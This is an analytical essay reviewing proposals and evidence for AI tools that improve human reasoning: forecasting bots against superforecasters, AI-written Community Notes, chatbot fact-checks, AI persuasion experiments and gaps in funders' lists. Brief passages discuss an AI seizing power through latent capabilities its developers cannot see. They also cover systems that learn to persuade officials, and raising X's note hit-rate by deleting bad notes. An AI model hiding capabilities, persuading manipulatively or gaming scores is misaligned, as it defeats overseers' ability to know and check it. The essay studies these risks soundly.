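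The examples in *Hackathon categories* are mostly for ordinary readers, writers and people having an argument. Coefficient Giving was mainly interested in lawmakers, senior officials and people developing risky technologies. In Forethought's January 2024 list, Finnveden suggests products for civil servants, researchers and consumers, without choosing between them. By August he prioritized AI companies and governments, because they have access to the best models and make important decisions.

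Reaching a few people can be enough if they are the right ones. One example is the health minister who wanted to know what would happen if companies had to check orders for synthetic DNA. If a good forecast persuades her to act, it doesn't matter whether anyone else reads it, and a public tool with a million users might never reach her. Finnveden also worries that outside tools could become uncompetitive if AI companies keep their best models to themselves, so he wants staff at those companies to be working on their own tools before that happens.

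In 2024 Finnveden expected friction in working with governments and feared that the technology wasn't yet good enough to help staff at AI companies. His second worry is weaker for forecasting now that an AI has won a tournament against some of the best human forecasters. But accuracy doesn't make people want forecasts. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* calls forecasting a solution in search of a problem, and says people should start with the problem instead of asking how forecasts could improve decisions. A tool builder who took this advice would ask a minister what problem she needs solved before building anything.

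Perhaps she already believes the DNA checks would work, but can't pass the law because many voters have read that it would stop hospitals from running ordinary tests. In that case, context notes on the articles those voters read would help her more than another forecast.

Helping only the powerful is also risky. Forethought warns that whoever has the best reasoning tools could use them to gain money or political influence, and then use that advantage to stay ahead. Gooen similarly worries about companies that can predict their customers' behaviour much better than the customers can. Finnveden thinks it is probably good for reasoning tools to become widely available quickly. He adds that if the tools are powerful enough, it could be essential for AI companies, governments and opposition parties to get them at about the same time, so that they can keep each other in check. A private AI adviser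 for a president's office might improve some very important decisions, but would also leave the opposition at a disadvantage.

The choice is less stark in practice. Tereick and Prieto expected most of the projects they funded to help with decisions in general, and only a minority to focus on global catastrophes. Finnveden's January list also suggests persuading AI companies to make their main products more neutral and better at citing sources, which would help both voters and ministers, since both use chatbots. Persuading companies seems the best option for truthfulness, although they will resist changes that make their products less pleasant to use, and ministers would still have to work out which questions to ask.

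### Tools, evaluations, institutions or laws

*Hackathon categories* and Coefficient Giving's call contain many tools and evaluations but propose no new public institution or law. Finnveden's January list includes all four kinds of proposal.

The lists' formats explain much of this, most obviously for a one-day hackathon. Coefficient Giving judged applications partly on their chance of success, which would be hard to estimate for a law because a legislature would have to pass it. An institution could spend a whole two-year grant before earning much of a reputation.

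But this doesn't explain every omission. Finnveden's proposed experiments on rules for AI persuasion would fit easily into a two-year grant, yet the call doesn't mention them. The forecasting team may have left policy to colleagues, since Coefficient Giving has other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, but this is a guess.

Evaluations are attractive because one small team can influence many companies without anyone's permission. Tereick and Prieto hoped that public results would start a "race to the top" among developers, but this only works if developers care about the results. An evaluator could pose as a thousand different voters and publish the contradictory promises that the campaign chatbot makes to drivers and environmentalists about fuel tax. The campaign might not care, because few of the voters who heard the promises will read the report.

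A law could fine the campaign, but a regulator would need much the same test to enforce it, so an evaluation looks like a sensible first step even for someone who wants legislation. A rule against contradictions would also be harder to abuse than a rule against falsehoods, because the regulator would compare two statements without deciding which is true. The regulator would still have to judge whether the statements really conflict, since a candidate might honestly support a higher tax in cities and a lower one in rural areas.

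The choice between tools and institutions may matter less than it seems, and Finnveden calls it partly a false dichotomy in Forethought's January list. An organisation that uses AI to research important questions would probably build a chatbot to explain its findings, and a tool's developers could research common questions in advance. The lists that offer only tools leave open who should run them. Forethought expects the builder's incentives to affect thousands of small design decisions, as well as pricing and access. A fact-checker whose owner earned money from advertising might end up quite different from the same tool run by a charity.

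### Could better reasoning tools make AI more dangerous?

A system that helps a government foresee a disaster might also help an AI company choose its next experiment. Finnveden, Gooen and Coefficient Giving all discuss this possibility and conclude that the work is worth doing.

In Forethought's January list, Finnveden distinguishes between making a model more capable and getting better at drawing out what it can already do. A *latent* capability is one that a model has but may not show. In his August essay, he gives the example of an AI trained to predict the stock market. The AI might develop powerful methods and interesting hypotheses about the world, while its developers see only the predicted prices. Training it to predict more accurately could add to its latent capabilities, whereas finding a way to make it explain its hypotheses honestly would draw out capabilities it already has.

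Finnveden is much more comfortable with drawing out capabilities. He thinks much of the risk comes from latent capabilities, because an AI that wanted to seize power could use abilities its developers don't know about. Drawing them out lets people learn what a system can do and use it to supervise other AI systems.

He concedes in a footnote to Forethought's January list that this could also speed up AI research, and so increase latent capabilities indirectly. He accepts that risk partly because he thinks most of the danger comes from mistakes, which better reasoning should reduce. He also thinks developers can quite likely build dangerous models by scaling up and tinkering with existing ones, so better reasoning wouldn't bring those models much sooner. To limit the risk, he would concentrate on neglected uses such as forecasting and avoid commercially attractive ones such as coding.

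Many projects both give models new skills and draw out skills they already have. In August, Finnveden recommended generating huge numbers of forecasting questions, partly to train models on them, and that training would presumably do both. He expects work on forecasting to somewhat reduce the amount of capability that people can't draw out, though he isn't fully confident. This would be difficult to check, because people haven't managed to observe that capability.

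Some critics doubt that anyone can separate good reasoning from capability. A commenter on *Anti-slop interventions*, a LessWrong post about AI output that looks better than it is, argues that an AI that produces slop is almost the same as an AI that doesn't work very well. If so, reducing slop would also make the AI better at dangerous tasks. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* accepts that teaching models to catch their own errors would make them more capable, but argues that it might still be good for alignment on balance. Such models might flatter users less and help more with the conceptual problems of alignment.

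The difficulty is probably greatest in philosophy and long-term strategy, where feedback is scarce. Making AI good at them may require improving its general ability to learn from a few examples, which would help with almost everything else too.

Finnveden's argument depends on how much a project speeds up helpful AI tools and how much it speeds up dangerous AI. If a good AI policy adviser would arrive in 30 months and a dangerous AI system in 36, people would have six months to use the adviser's help. A project that brings the adviser forward by six months and the dangerous system by one would extend this to eleven months. A project that brings both forward by six would still leave six months with the adviser, but less time for all other preparation. None of the three offers an estimate of these effects.

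Gooen argues that altruistic developers can limit the harm by stopping if their own tools ever indicate that further work would do more harm than good. He also thinks better tools are unlikely to mainly speed up dangerous AI. That would require AI companies to get smarter about building AI without getting much smarter about making it safe, even though an accident would hurt them too. People who could stop them would also be getting smarter.

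This relies on the tools being able to forecast the long-run effects of their own development, which is especially hard. Forethought points out that very long-run forecasts are difficult to evaluate, so a tool that predicts next month's news very well might be badly wrong about this. The warning might also come too late, since developers can't take back a method they have published. Other companies may not stop either, so a company could correctly forecast that the race is dangerous, but also that dropping out alone would barely reduce the danger and would make it lose its lead. Gooen hopes that better-informed organisations will be better at avoiding such traps, but he says people should watch for AI companies adopting the tools faster than everyone else without becoming more careful.

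He is also fairly relaxed about misuse. He expects governments such as North Korea's to use better forecasts to control their populations, but guesses that improvements in Western governments will outweigh this harm. He doesn't calculate this, and the people harmed wouldn't be the ones who benefit.

In Coefficient Giving's call, Tereick and Prieto rely on the modest size of their grants and the focus on applications. They also tried to define the call so that it wouldn't encourage systems with "agentic or deceptive potential" (systems that might pursue goals on their own or mislead people).

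Tereick and Prieto's argument from size is in tension with their hopes for evaluations. They wanted a small grant for a public benchmark to influence the much larger budgets of AI companies. If a truthfulness benchmark can do that, a forecasting benchmark can also lead companies to spend more on the general reasoning skills it happens to reward. They name "benchmark-climbing" as one way their grants might accelerate AI, but they don't explain why the race they want would avoid it.

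The limits on scope are also hard to apply. An AI forecaster that searches the web, chooses what to read next and runs its own calculations is already somewhat agentic. The call also asks for written rationales and suggests tailoring them to decision-makers with different backgrounds and idiosyncrasies. This could help a minister without a scientific education understand a forecast about DNA orders, but a system that learns which explanation each official finds convincing is also learning to persuade officials. Before releasing such a system, developers could have it explain some deliberately wrong forecasts and test whether the tailoring makes officials more likely to believe those too.

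## What tests show about the most repeated ideas

Most of the lists came out before anyone could say how well the tools they recommend most often would work, and the better tests are all recent. When Finnveden and Gooen recommended AI forecasting in 2024, the best human forecasters were still clearly more accurate than AI. X didn't let AI systems propose Community Notes until September 2025.

### Forecasting bots against the best human forecasters

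The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of the overall score comes from *market questions*, which FRI takes from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The other half comes from *dataset questions*, which software generates from records such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. In July 2026, FRI announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, writes sub-questions, searches for recent evidence and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

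"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good". FRI tested whether the data rule out equal accuracy between the superforecasters and the AI systems. They don't for Cassi AI's system ($p = 0.41$) or for those from xAI and Google DeepMind, though the latter results are somewhat closer to doing so (0.14 to 0.16). But a small test can miss a real difference, and *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data, counts only 57 resolved market questions behind the superforecasters' score. Those 57 questions make up half the score, because market questions as a group carry the same weight as the 521 dataset questions.

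It helps to know how big the gap was before it closed. In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, put the Brier scores on market questions in April at about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. The AI's error was therefore about 50% larger. Here is how a similar gap could arise on four made-up questions:

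| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates in June? | Yes | 90% | 0.010 | 85% | 0.023 |
| Will the mayor win re-election? | Yes | 85% | 0.023 | 80% | 0.040 |
| Will the strike last beyond Friday? | No | 20% | 0.040 | 25% | 0.063 |
| Will the minister resign by autumn? | No | 30% | 0.090 | 35% | 0.123 |
| Average | | | 0.041 | | 0.062 |

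Forecaster B is just five percentage points less sure of the right answer each time. Few decisions would depend on that difference, so AI forecasts may have been good enough for many purposes some time before July.

Good Judgment disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*, objecting that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and FRI admits that this becomes less reliable over time. The adjusted scores do seem to change, so it is only safe to compare scores published at the same time. By August, the superforecasters' published market score corresponded to a Brier score of about 0.060, compared with the 0.039 that Good Judgment had given in April. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, so the change presumably came from the adjustment or from questions that resolved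 later.

*What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from Good Judgment, adds that many questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where AI benefits from quick access to data. One superforecaster pointed out that if FRI tests enough systems, one will eventually beat the human score by luck. Suppose that 20 slightly inferior systems each have a 10% chance of doing so. If their luck were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. (In fact they answer many of the same questions, so the chance would be lower.)

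Good Judgment has an obvious interest in this dispute, but its objections are reasonable. However, the human score is the median forecast of a group, which usually beats most of the group's members, so it is harder to beat than a typical member's score. The groups averaged eight superforecasters per question, according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a developers' report on another AI system. FRI plans to collect new superforecasts in autumn 2026, which should show whether the main objection is right.

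Metaculus has compared bots with professional forecasters on the same questions, so its comparison doesn't need an old baseline. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports four quarterly contests between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots, where a score below zero means the bots did worse. The bots scored −11.3 and −8.9 in the second half of 2024, then −17.7 and −20.0 in the first half of 2025. Only the −8.9 result could plausibly be due to chance, and the bots weren't catching up over this period.

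In February 2026 Metaculus (2026) announced FutureEval, a new benchmark on which professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. By July, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had extrapolated from Metaculus data to estimate scores of about 31 for the best AI systems and 36 for the top professionals.

An AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup on 5 September, beating hundreds of other entrants. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times, and three of the top five places are harder to attribute to luck than one. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), written shortly before the Cup ended, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. Its author works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, so he has no obvious reason to play down the AIs' success. The human competitors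 shared $5,000, which may not have been enough to attract the best professionals or much of their time.

### Distant, unlikely and conditional events

All the Cup's questions resolved by September. On ForecastBench, a system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts, so its first ranking depends on events within those 50 days. Neither contest shows how well AI would predict events five or ten years away, which people preparing for transformative AI often want to know.

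Skill at forecasts a few weeks ahead may not carry over to longer ones. Hindustan Times mentions a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. If good forecasters differ from others partly because their accuracy declines more slowly as they look further ahead, a 50-day contest could miss an important difference between people and AI.

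Rare events are difficult to test at any range. Suppose that the true chance of a disaster is 1% and a forecaster says 3%. Her error could lead a government to spend three times too much on preparing for it. But on average it costs her only

$$(0.03 - 0.01)^2 = 0.0004$$

in Brier score, a fiftieth of the gap that Good Judgment reported in April. To tell her apart from a perfect forecaster with reasonable confidence (a difference of two standard errors), researchers would need about 400 independent questions like this. If the true chance were one in a thousand and she said three in a thousand, they would need about 4,000. Nobody can collect that many independent questions about engineered pandemics, so a bot could do very well on every current leaderboard and still be badly wrong about the risks that worry the lists' authors most.

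Experts consulted for *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, which Coefficient Giving especially wanted. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average smart person, and they expected a proper benchmark to take a few more months.

Bots may also add little when a prediction market already exists. If a market gives an event a 70% chance, a bot that copies this number gets the market's score without any insight of its own. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) reports that this is roughly true of general-purpose models across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, and that superforecasters added far more in the one round that had data on them. This is an unreviewed preprint from a little-known company, so it deserves limited weight. Specialised systems may do better. FutureSearch had made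 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market, though a few months of profit could be luck. The minister with a question about DNA orders has no market price to copy, so it matters a lot to her whether the bot can work out an answer itself.

### AI-written notes on X

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested AI-written Community Notes on X. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system posted 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts. Over 42,000 of X's volunteer raters rated both kinds of notes and could see which were AI-written.

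X showed the public 18% of the human notes and 13% of the AI notes, but this gap may not mean that people wrote better notes. The AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings.

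Li and Bakker therefore looked at the individual ratings and found that people on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI notes as more helpful than human notes on average. The advantage was small. In the centre, the difference was about 0.1 on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). When people rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, they gave them the same rating 71% of the time and preferred the AI note in 54% of the other cases.

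The AI was worse than human writers at judging when a note was needed. Among ratings that were at least partly critical, raters tagged AI notes as unnecessary 37% of the time, compared with 26% for human notes. Often this was because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. This is a problem for proposals to put context notes on every web page, since the web contains many jokes and opinions.

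X's own team has built a much larger system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that in June 2026 their AI wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters approved for display, while using only 22% of the ratings. They didn't randomly assign posts to people and AI, and the AI chose which posts to attempt. Among posts with an approved note, 42% had notes only from AI. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but perhaps nobody else was interested in some of those posts.

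These results also bear on Forethought's plan to display a note once a model predicts that readers will approve of it. X's system already includes several such predictors. One picks promising posts, others reject weak drafts, and another deletes notes after a few bad ratings. Yet raters approved a note on only 8% to 10% of the posts where the system submitted one through the four regular feeds. Many of the other notes didn't get enough ratings, and a developer could set a stricter threshold for display. But replacing the raters with today's predictor would be a major change.

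Both teams measured approval, and neither checked whether the notes were true. Approval and accuracy probably go together most of the time. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of a set of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but people wrote those notes. X has trained one of its note-writing models on what raters found helpful in the past. That could teach the model to be accurate, or to sound fair and cite respectable sources even when it's wrong.

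### Whether AI fact-checks make people's beliefs more accurate

An early experiment, *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), found that people who saw ChatGPT's assessments of political headlines became no better overall at telling true ones from false ones. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but it called 20% of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65%, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses the data.

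Newer systems are much more accurate. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), by He, Horne and Nevo, describes two experiments with 705 Americans. People rated their trust in a political headline on a five-point scale, discussed it with a chatbot that could search the web, and rated it again. The chatbots, based on GPT-5.1, judged 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, depending on the type of headline and on whether the researchers had given the chatbot a left-wing or right-wing slant.

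| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict did about as much harm as a correct one did good. The benefit therefore depends on how often the chatbot is right. With 85% correct verdicts and 15% wrong ones, the first experiment's figures imply an average gain in trust for true headlines of

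$$0.85 \times 0.93 - 0.15 \times 0.96 \approx 0.65.$$

With the old ChatGPT's error rates, the same figures imply a *loss* of about 0.46, mostly because it was so often unsure. (The second experiment's figures imply almost no change, since "unverifiable" didn't reduce trust in true headlines there.)

The chatbots in these experiments had an easier job than most fact-checkers. He, Horne and Nevo took the false headlines from fact-checking sites such as Snopes and told the chatbots to cite such sites where possible, so the answer had often already been published. A rumour that started an hour ago would be harder to check. People also gave their second rating right after seeing the chatbot's answer, so any change in their opinion may not have lasted.

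Chatbots that users can ask to check posts on X do less well. *@Grok Is This True?* compares two of them, Grok and Perplexity, which flatly contradicted each other on 14% of the posts that both had rated. But in an experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading such fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

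Using AI to judge one claim may not teach people to judge the next. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, followed 67 people for a month. Participants were 21% more accurate when an AI helped them tell real news from fake, but by the fourth week they were 15% worse at judging new items alone. The study was small and used only a handful of items per session. The researchers also removed the six items that the AI got wrong, so the 21% gain is probably an overestimate. If the decline is real, people who rely on an AI fact-checker could become worse at judging news when it is unavailable.

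### AI that out-persuades experts

The same ability to change minds can be used for any cause. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and earned more if they did well.

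The AI beat every group. It moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. After some of the debaters spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, while canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by 7 pence.

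Most of the effect on opinions faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to a paid survey and chatted for about 14 minutes, and few voters would chat that long with a campaign's chatbot.

The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to the length and speed of a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether people thought their partner had lied had almost no connection with how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

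These findings count against some of the tools meant to resist persuasion. Forethought's sketch of rhetoric highlighting looks partly for loaded language, but the AI used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so the tool might underline more of what the people wrote. Listing lots of facts seems to work about as well whether or not the facts are right, which makes it look like a fairly symmetric technique in Davidson's terms. His detector could still warn people about it, but they wouldn't know from the warning whether to believe the conclusion. Earlier research also found that labelling a message as AI-generated didn't reduce its effect.

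A tool that checks claims looks more promising, but it would have to check 37 claims in 15 minutes and get the user to read the results. Slowing the AI down would also help. This removes its advantage over experts but leaves it about as persuasive as an elite debater. These are guesses, because none of the four experiments gave listeners any protection. The next step is to repeat one of the experiments with a fact-checker on the listener's screen and have half of the persuaders argue for something false. A good tool would reduce persuasion towards false conclusions much more than towards true ones.

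### Clues about argument tools and truthfulness tests

None of these experiments tested an argument map, an AI mediator, or a debate between two AIs in front of a human judge, but some of the results are relevant.

Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were poor judges of accuracy when they heard only one side. In a debate, a second AI could point out false claims, which might make up for this. But if the number of claims sways judges, the AI that writes more could win whether or not it is right. Debates should probably give both sides the same short word limit.

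In He, Horne and Nevo's experiments, correct fact-checks increased both liberals' and conservatives' trust in true headlines but didn't bring the two groups closer together. In the first experiment, conservatives started out slightly more sceptical of true headlines that had needed a fact-check, and the difference was about the same afterwards. In the second, people could choose their chatbot, and most liberals picked the left-wing one and most conservatives the right-wing one. The groups began with similar trust in true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press, but their trust differed slightly by the end. This suggests that a tool can make both sides better informed without helping them to agree, so researchers who test a crux finder should measure knowledge and agreement separately.

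*@Grok Is This True?* also has lessons for truthfulness evaluations. It compared Grok and Perplexity with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok's verdicts matched the fact-checkers' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, but the fact-checkers agreed with each other only 64% of the time. An evaluator who used one fact-checker's verdicts as the answer key would mark another fact-checker wrong on about a third of the posts. The versions of Grok available to programmers also matched the fact-checkers more often than the version that replies to users on X. An evaluator who tested only the programmers' versions would have published too high a score for the one the public uses. Evans and colleagues feared a similar problem, that a company might deploy a different system from the one it had certified.

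Tereick and Prieto hoped that public scores would make developers compete. ForecastBench shows that this can happen, since xAI and Google DeepMind both submit systems to it. But companies can boast about accurate forecasts. A forecasting leaderboard can't show whether they would also compete for low flattery scores, which would mean giving up something users like.

X also uses the score to set how many notes an AI writer may submit. A writer with a "hit rate" of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% may submit 500. The rate is the number of notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by the total. If a writer submits 100 notes, and 15 are rated helpful and 10 unhelpful, its hit rate is 5%. If it notices the 10 bad notes early and deletes them, they stay in the total but are no longer subtracted, so its rate rises to 15%. X's own system deletes notes this way. X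 has good reason to allow this, because it saves raters' time, but the score triples without any note getting better. A truthfulness score tied to money or market access would give developers similar reasons to look for the easiest way to raise it.

### How the evidence compares with the lists

Forecasting bots have the strongest evidence of the four ideas and appear on the most lists (eight). FRI and Metaculus have scored them against some of the best human forecasters, often on questions whose answers nobody could have looked up. The bots have roughly caught up on short-range questions. Fact-checks and context notes, which appear on five lists, come second. Their field trials are large but measure approval, while the experiments that measure accuracy mostly use headlines that somebody had already checked.

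Truthfulness evaluations are on seven lists and crux finding is on three, but the experiments above test neither directly, so they don't show which should come third. The literature that Tereick and Prieto cite suggests that researchers can at least measure sycophancy. The strongest evidence for truthfulness evaluations would be a developer changing a model because of a bad score, especially if the change made the model less popular.

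## What none of the lists proposes

Finnveden's January 2024 list for Forethought, Coefficient Giving's call, and Forethought's design sketches together propose all thirteen recurring ideas. A useful idea missing from all three is therefore a good candidate for a gap, although one of the other lists may include it. In this table, "absent" means absent from these three texts.

| Possible gap | Nearest proposal | Status |
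|---|---|---|
| Gathering new evidence | Surveys, paid experts, analysis of public records | Proposed, except for reporting and measurement on the ground |
| Planted sources | Detecting sources that only cite each other; tests on deceptive texts | Proposed |
| Coordinated raters | None | Absent |
| AI systems as readers | Databases of traced claims for AI systems to consult | On one list only |
| Loss of skill in users | Exercises, tutoring, classroom tools | Partly proposed |
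| Appeals by people a tool misjudges | Objections to single links in a chain of sources | Absent |
| The toolmaker's liability | A transparent method | Named as a worry, with no project |
| Paying to run a tool for years | Selling to businesses; a government agency | Partly proposed |
| A result that would end the project | Lobbying chatbot makers if separate tools prove no better | Absent |
| Other languages and countries | Leong's comparison of how cultures understand wisdom | Absent |

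### Gaps that are partly filled

Most of the tools process text that already exists, but some would look for new information. Gooen wanted his system to run surveys and pay experts. Forethought proposes *automated OSINT* (open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information) in its sketches of tools for strategic awareness. A reader could click on a news story and see what the people in it stand to gain and what they may be hiding. Forethought concedes that the most useful facts are often private, and that the tool would give people another reason to reveal information selectively. The tool also wouldn't gather facts that nobody has recorded, as a reporter does in a courtroom or a technician does at a river. Provenance tracing can follow a claim about water back to the original measurements only if somebody took them.

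Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI could improve or damage people's understanding of the world, raises the worry that people will use AI to sabotage reasoning tools. Provenance tracing and Coefficient Giving's tests on deceptive texts would both help protect against planted sources.

Coordinated raters are a different problem. In the earlier example of Community Notes, 90 raters in one camp approved of a note and ten in the other rejected it, so the formula credited it with 0.5. Suppose that somebody adds 40 fake accounts, each with a long history of voting like the second camp, and has them all approve the note. Approval in that camp rises from 0% to 80%, and the note's credit rises to

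$$\frac{1 + 0.8}{2} = 0.9.$$

It now beats the note that 80% of each camp genuinely liked. AI makes it easier to give fake accounts a believable history, so anyone extending context notes to the whole web would need a defence against them.

Only the sketches propose anything for AI systems that read contested information on somebody's behalf. A card displayed by the browser may never reach an AI agent that reads the text of a page. For fields where reliability is crucial, Forethought suggests building databases of claims and their sources that AI models could consult before answering. In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought expects the quality of AI systems' own reasoning to eventually matter more and more, but leaves that subject for other work.

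People who rely on these tools may also lose the ability to manage without them. Forethought lists this risk in *AI for AI for Epistemics* but proposes no project to address it. Two other proposals address it in part. In Forethought's January list, Finnveden suggests that AI could write exercises for habits of thought a user wants to practise, and the sketch of rhetoric highlighting includes a classroom version that explains each fault to students. None of the lists seems to propose routinely checking users who aren't doing exercises. To look for the decline that Rani and colleagues reported, the developer of a fact-checking tool could switch it off for some volunteers one week in eight and test them.

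### Appeals, money and when to stop

A tool that rates people will sometimes be wrong about them. Suppose a reliability tracker catches 90% of false statements but also marks 5% of true ones as false. If it checks 100 statements by a careful politician, 96 of them true, it will mark about 8.4 as false, and 4.8 of those will be true. If it checks 100 statements by a careless politician, 60 of them true, it will mark 39 as false, and three of those will be true. More than half of the marks against the careful politician are mistakes, compared with one in thirteen of those against the careless one, so the careful politician has much more reason to want an appeal.

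Forethought's sketch of reliability tracking suggests that the toolmaker could avoid being sued by using a very transparent method and making clear that the tool only reports what the method produces. This might protect the company, but it wouldn't give a politician a way to correct her rating. Provenance tracing would let people object to individual links, and readers could rate context notes, but neither proposal sets a deadline for answering objections or makes anyone responsible for answering them. Forethought also sketches cheap AI arbitration of disputes as a separate technology, which a toolmaker could presumably adapt.

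Appeals would also add to the running costs. Rating 10,000 public figures at $100 each would cost $1 million, the top of the range Coefficient Giving expected for a typical grant. The developer would need more money to keep the ratings up to date and to answer complaints. Forethought suggests selling assessments of companies' statements to investors, and compares a possible consumer product to antivirus software. Investors have little reason to pay for ratings of local politicians, though. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought recommends persuading AI companies, governments and major philanthropic funders to take an interest. Finnveden's non-partisan agency would presumably have a regular public budget, but it would advise the government instead of running tools for the public.

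None of the three texts proposes that project teams state in advance what result would make them stop. Forethought comes closest in its sketches of "angels-on-the-shoulder", tools that help people make decisions they won't regret. It admits that dedicated tools might be no better than ordinary chatbots, in which case it would be best to try to influence the companies that make the chatbots, but it doesn't say how anyone would determine this. The judging criteria for the Future of Life Foundation's competition also require an improvement on an ordinary AI research tool, but judges use them to award prizes rather than to decide whether the work should continue.

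A stopping rule needn't be complicated. A team building a fact-checker could give it to 200 people and an ordinary chatbot to another 200, and agree to stop unless the first group judges headlines at least five percentage points more accurately. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of the difference is

$$12\sqrt{\frac{2}{200}} = 1.2 \text{ points},$$

so the test could easily detect a gap of that size. Without such a rule, projects end for reasons that teach other people little. Neither the winding down of Gooen's institute nor the closure of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund shows which tools failed to help their users.

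### Beyond English-speaking countries

In its call, Coefficient Giving accepted applications from anywhere in the world but didn't ask for tools or tests in languages other than English. Finnveden's examples in January, such as the Congressional Budget Office, were mostly American.

Adapting a tool to another country can take more than translation. The simplified formula for Community Notes describes each rater's viewpoint with a single number. If people in a country are divided by both religion and region, that number might mostly reflect religion. A note could then pass with support from both religious groups, even if nearly all its supporters came from the same region.

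Foreign sources can also correct errors at home. In *The good, the bad and the ugly*, Forethought says that what people say in other countries is one limit on how distorted beliefs can become. A fact-checker that consulted only English sources would make little use of this. The omission is also odd because many of the authors hope rival countries will reach agreements about AI, and those countries would need tools that both sides trust.

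### Getting people to want the truth

In a comment on that essay on Forethought's newsletter, a reader suggests that motivating people to look for the truth may be most of the task. The reader describes good outcomes as roughly the product of whether people are trying to understand and whether they can do so effectively. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose people try to understand an issue 20% of the time and succeed in half of their attempts, so they understand it 10% of the time. A tool that made every attempt succeed would double this to 20%. If people tried 80% of the time with no better tools, the figure would be 40%.

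The reader adds that the two factors affect each other. People who feel threatened may turn to a group for security and say whatever shows loyalty to it. They may also give up when the truth is hard to find. A flood of fake evidence can have this effect even if nobody believes it, because people correctly conclude that they can't tell what is real. A tool that made checking easy might therefore also make people more willing to check.

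In *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century*, Goldhaber also thinks that getting people to use such tools is plausibly the biggest challenge, and that understanding a problem is not enough without the will to act on it.

None of the three texts contains a project whose main purpose is to make readers care more about accuracy. Some proposals would give speakers a reason to be accurate. Forethought wants to make a good reliability score a point of pride for technology pundits, perhaps with a leaderboard that also rewards interesting claims. It also suggests a version for use inside companies, so that bosses listen to people whose predictions come true and employees gain less from office politics. For readers, Forethought recommends market research into what would make people use the tools. Finnveden proposes surveys on what makes people trust AI, but people can trust a fact-checker and still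 use it only to win arguments, without caring more about accuracy.

An experiment could show how much this matters. Researchers would divide participants into four equal groups and give them a fact-checker, a promise of money for correct answers, both, or neither. If payment alone improved answers more than the tool alone did, many participants could already have found the truth but hadn't bothered. If the tool helped mainly those who were promised money, giving it to everyone for free would probably achieve little.

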